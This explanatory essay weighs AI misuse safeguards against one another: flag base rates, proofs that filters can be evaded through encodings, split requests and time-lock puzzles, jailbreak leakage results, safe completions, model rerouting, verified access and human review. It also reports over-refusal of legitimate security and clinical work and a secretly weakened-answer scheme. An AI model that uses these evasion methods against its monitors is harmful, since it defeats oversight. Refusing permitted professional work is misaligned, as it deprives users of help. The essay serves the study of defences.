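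The next table adds more invented assumptions. Reviewers spend five minutes on each flag, uphold 90 per cent of correct flags, and uphold 2 per cent of incorrect ones. All errors are independent.

| | False-positive rate 1% | False-positive rate 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 0.9% | 15% |
| Time needed to review them all | 841 hours | 49 hours |
| Correct flags after review | 29% | 89% |
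| Harmless users flagged at least once in 100 conversations | 63% | 5% |

Blocking one answer can be reasonable even when most flags are wrong. If p is the chance that a flag is correct, blocking is worthwhile when p times the harm prevented exceeds (1 − p) times the harm done by wrongly blocking an answer. The harm prevented has to be about 110 times as large as the harm of a wrong block if p is 0.9 per cent, and about 6 times as large if p is 15 per cent. Blocking help with a biological weapon would be worthwhile in either case, but blocking help with a spam email might be worthwhile only when p is 15 per cent.

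A ban needs much stronger evidence, because it can cut someone off from a tool their work depends on. If each flag came from a different account, banning on the flag alone would remove about 500 harmless users along with 90 attackers, even at the lower rate. Human review can supply more evidence only if the reviewers have information or judgement that the monitor lacks. Reviewers who read the same ambiguous text may repeat the monitor's mistakes.

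### What the impossibility proofs rule out

Better monitors would improve these figures, but several proofs show that filtering can't be perfect under certain conditions.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examines filters that judge the meaning of a text. Its first result applies Rice's theorem (1953) to requests and answers that contain programs. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do, so no filter can recognise every malicious program without error. Strictly, the theorem applies to machines with unlimited memory, and it does not rule out a filter that classifies most programs correctly.

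Their second result also covers text of limited length. Suppose the model will encode its answer in any reversible way the user asks for, and the filter sees only the encoded answer. A sentence about the weather could then encode a forbidden text. A filter that has to block everything that might decode into something forbidden must therefore block either every output or none. But a filter that weighs probabilities can allow the sentence about the weather, since few users would have such a code. The theorem also doesn't cover a filter that reads the request along with the answer.

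The paper's third argument concerns requests split across separate conversations, so that the filter sees only one part at a time. In the worst case, two different permitted replies, used repeatedly, can convey a forbidden text bit by bit, much as yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret number. However, the user often needs to know how the parts fit together. For example, someone who knows which letters to ask for, and in what order, already has the text. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a security problem and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

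A year later, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measured how much an attacker learns from a set of answers. They used multiple-choice questions for which knowing the right answer counts as forbidden knowledge. If the attacker's confidence in the right answer rises from p₀ to p₁, then

leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀).

With natural logarithms, a rise in the attacker's confidence in an answer from 0.1 to 0.9 gives a leakage of about 2. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold but gives only 0.02, because the attacker still doesn't believe the answer.

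In one experiment, a small model, Mistral-7B, attacked a larger model protected by the Llama Guard 3 filter. On biology questions, average leakage was 0.95 when the attacker split the question into parts and 0.43 when it used an automated jailbreak. The filter raised 0.34 flags per split attack and 1.15 per jailbreak. On chemistry questions, the difference in leakage was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

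One proposed defence limits leakage by sometimes replacing the real answer with an empty one. Suppose the most revealing answer would leak 0.5, and the defender will accept a total leak of 1 over 20 questions, or 0.05 per question. If the answers are independent given what the attacker already believes, the system can give the real answer only 0.05 / 0.5 = 10 per cent of the time, so it keeps only a tenth of its usefulness on the subjects where the defender applies this rule.

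They also proved that any defence with such a limit restricts what harmless users can learn. The restriction is tightest for people who want to know the same things as the attacker, such as virologists and security researchers. The guarantee requires the defender to estimate the worst possible leak and to limit the number of questions, which is hard when an attacker can open several accounts.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, asked whether a cheap filter can protect an expensive model. Their main proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. One such puzzle asks for

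r^(2ᵗ) mod n,

the remainder after dividing by n, where n is the product of two secret primes. A solver who doesn't know the primes is believed to have no faster method than squaring r repeatedly, t times in a row. Take r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77. The solver squares ten times and gets 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 = 7 × 11, so powers of 2 repeat every 6 × 10 = 60 steps. The exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 therefore reduces to 4, and the answer is 2⁴ = 16. With large primes and a large t, the maker saves an enormous amount of work.

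Ball and colleagues show that, if time-lock puzzles are secure, then for some models no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. In their proof, the attacker locks a harmful request inside a time-lock puzzle and hides the puzzle in an innocent-looking prompt. The model runs long enough to solve the puzzle, but the filter doesn't.

The researchers constructed the models in their proof for that purpose, and concede that the models' behaviour may be contrived, since an ordinary model doesn't search its prompts for hidden puzzles. They argue that attackers have exploited flaws that once looked equally artificial, as in the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The proof assumes that the filter can't inspect the model's internals, so it doesn't apply to probes that read activations or show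 how well they work.

A companion theorem covers filters that read the model's answers, even filters that run longer than the model. It applies when the harm depends on consequences that neither the model nor the filter can check. If the harm is easy to recognise in the text, an output filter can still work.

These theorems rule out certain guarantees of perfect filtering. They don't predict how many ordinary attacks a filter will miss, so a defender can still use an imperfect filter and choose a response that limits the damage from its errors.

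### Choosing something other than refusal

The main alternatives to refusal distribute the cost of mistakes differently.

| Response | Cost to a harmless user | If the purpose is well hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Give only safe detail | A less specific answer | Limits each answer, but not what several answers add up to |
| Pass the request to a weaker model | A weaker answer | Helps if the subject of the request still triggers the switch |
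| Verify professionals | Paperwork and delay, or exclusion | Fails if the attacker controls a verified account |
| Review the conversation later | Less privacy and a risk of a wrongful ban | Can reveal a pattern, but only after the answers |

### Answers limited to safe detail

OpenAI's safe-completions approach focuses on the safety of the answer rather than on the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with judging the request, using a technical question about pyrotechnics. OpenAI's older model o3 answered the question in full when it was worded neutrally, but refused a slightly more suspicious request for the same information.

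Safe-completion training teaches a model to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers a reason and alternatives. During reinforcement learning, the reward is

r = h × s,

where h measures how helpful the response is and s how safe it is, both from 0 to 1. Suppose a full answer to a dangerous question has h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a general explanation has h = 0.6 and s = 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the explanation.

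OpenAI also changed the policy behind the safety score, so that the score now depends on whether a response would make harmful action materially easier. If a user asks how car thieves operate, the model can give a broad overview of well-known methods. If the user states an intention to cause harm, the model should refuse even information that the policy would otherwise allow.

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers rated 90 per cent of responses safe from the model with safe-completion training and 87 per cent from the model with refusal training. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30 per cent. In automated grading, safe-completion training improved safety most on prompts with an unclear purpose, but slightly reduced it on openly malicious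 prompts about illicit activity. The researchers think the extra failures on those prompts were mostly minor.

GPT-5, which had this training, also produced less severe failures than o3. Among unsafe responses to prompts related to biological risk, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. The two models differed in many other ways, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

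Safe completions should resist disguised wording better than refusals do, because an answer is equally dangerous whatever purpose the user gives. They protect less well against decomposition, since each part of a split request may deserve a full answer. In Brown and colleagues' biology test, GPT-5's answers to split questions raised the attacker's score by about 20 points.

OpenAI still uses safe completions, but alongside classifiers. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a user who wants a working demonstration of a published software flaw. For an ordinary user, the system either flags the chat or declines and offers defensive help, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. This help is useful to someone checking whether they are exposed, but not to a tester who has to show that a repair works.

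Other researchers still have the model refuse, but try to make its refusals more helpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes adjusting a model's activations so that its refusals include explanations and constructive alternatives. This can make a mistaken refusal less frustrating, but it isn't meant to give professionals the restricted detail they need.

### Passing the request to a weaker model

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers redirected requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities, to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic told users when this happened. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no substitute answer because, according to Anthropic's help page, the safeguards block them.

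Sending flagged requests to a weaker model suits cases where the flags are unreliable. A harmless user flagged by mistake still gets the weaker model's answer, so the developer can tolerate more false alarms. A flagged attacker gets no more help than the weaker model can give. This approach also depends less on judging the user's purpose, because the classifiers can flag a whole subject. It is easier to invent a reason for a virology question than to make the question look unrelated to virology. But if an attacker splits the goal into parts that look like general chemistry or ordinary programming, the stronger model may still answer them.

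Anthropic reported that the switch affected fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. In tests that used blocking instead of the switch, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cybersecurity tasks, but nobody in those tests was trying to evade the classifiers. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

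The early classifiers also flagged harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, although Fable was answering it normally by publication. In August, Anthropic cut biology-related switches by about 85 per cent in its tests, which mainly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users of the September update, Fable 5.1, could expect roughly 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

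These reductions don't show how many of the remaining interventions are mistakes. They do suggest that many of the original ones were avoidable.

Anthropic had also planned, without telling users, to weaken answers to some requests about developing advanced AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the company estimated this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Critics objected that people couldn't trust a tool whose answers might be secretly weakened. Anthropic soon replaced the hidden measure with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. Willison, a software developer, quotes the company as admitting, "We made the wrong tradeoff".

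A hidden response has one security advantage, because attackers can use a visible switch to learn which messages trigger the classifier. But it also prevents harmless users from noticing an error, reporting it or going elsewhere. A researcher could unknowingly base work on a deliberately weakened answer.

### Verified access for professionals

A developer can also verify who is asking. OpenAI offered three levels of access with GPT-5.5 in May 2026.

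| Access | Intended work |
|---|---|
| Standard GPT-5.5 | General use, with ordinary safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Most defensive security work |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Authorised attacks on systems to test their defences |

The second level reduces refusals for tasks such as analysing malicious software and checking repairs, but still blocks requests such as stealing passwords or attacking other people's systems. The third level allows more, with stronger checks on users and closer monitoring. In OpenAI's examples, verified users at the second level could get the demonstration that the standard model withheld, but only GPT-5.5-Cyber would try it on a live target.

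Verification can also make flags on everyone else more reliable. In the example with 590 flags, suppose that 300 of the 500 false alarms come from professionals. If those professionals all move to a separate service and no attackers go with them, 90 of the remaining 290 flags are correct. The share of correct flags rises from 15 to 31 per cent without any change to the monitor.

A verified person can still misuse the access or lose control of the account. OpenAI therefore requires phishing-resistant login for its most permissive models. It also says that wider access depends on knowing more about which systems users are targeting and whether they have permission. Verifying a user's identity doesn't establish either. OpenAI has published examples of how the access levels differ, but no figures on misuse by verified users.

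Anthropic has moved in the same direction. In October, it introduced three levels in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which acknowledged that its generally available models still "block most cyber work". *Claude Mythos 5.2* also invites life scientists to apply for advanced biology access. These programmes help people whose employers can vouch for them, but may exclude independent researchers, students and small organisations that can't easily document their work. Having to wait for access is also a burden on applicants.

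### Human review after the answer

Human reviewers can consider context that a fast classifier misses. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag possible violence and other violations, and trained staff then examine the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time. Staff can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. OpenAI contacts the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Users can appeal against bans.

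An appeal can provide evidence that wasn't in the conversation, such as a contract for security testing. OpenAI doesn't report how often reviewers disagree with the automated flags or how often appeals succeed, so outsiders can't calculate the error rate of the whole process.

Because review happens after a delay, it can stop a long project that needs repeated help, but can't take back an answer that has already completed a harmful goal. Reviewers also depend on the monitor to select cases. They may recognise a split attack when they see the whole history, but if the monitor flags none of its messages, they may never look. Most flags are likely to be wrong, so most of the private conversations reviewers read will be harmless.

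### How much caution is justified?

Wrongly refusing a request can cause serious harm. *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on AI safeguards, describes models that may refuse to help security researchers even when a product's owner has authorised the work. If the refusal delays a repair, everyone who uses the product remains exposed. Clinicians can lose help too. In the rare-disease test of Fable 5, the safeguard blocked nearly every case.

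Some security experts think that restrictions can give attackers an advantage. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 100 security leaders asked the US government to reverse the export controls that had led Anthropic to suspend the model in June. They argued that the ban deprived defenders of a tool while a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI took its place. Their letter concerned the loss of the whole model, but a similar argument applies to broad filters. Attackers can use stolen accounts or unrestricted models, while defenders who follow the rules lose access to help.

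Customers can leave as well. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that directs requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions.

The opposing argument is strongest in biology, where legitimate and harmful work can require the same steps. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose developers must grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Capable attackers can therefore present dangerous work as ordinary research. If the result could be catastrophic, a good explanation from the user isn't enough, because a harmless researcher and a careful attacker would give the same one. Anthropic also defends its broad early filter on the grounds that waiting for a better one would have delayed the model's release for everyone by weeks or months.

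Under the earlier rule for blocking, even if only one request in a million is harmful, refusing them all is worthwhile when the harm prevented is more than about a million times the harm caused by one refusal. A severe enough outcome could meet that condition. But the harm prevented includes only what the answer would add to what the attacker could already do, and the harm caused by refusals includes delayed treatments and unrepaired software.

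When the purpose of a cybersecurity question is unclear, verified access and limited answers are usually better than a general refusal, because defenders need the same knowledge to repair a flaw that attackers need to exploit it. The case for withholding an answer from the public, whatever the stated purpose, is strongest when the answer would remove a major obstacle to mass harm and isn't available elsewhere. Researchers who need it must then get it through a channel that checks their institution, project and safety controls.
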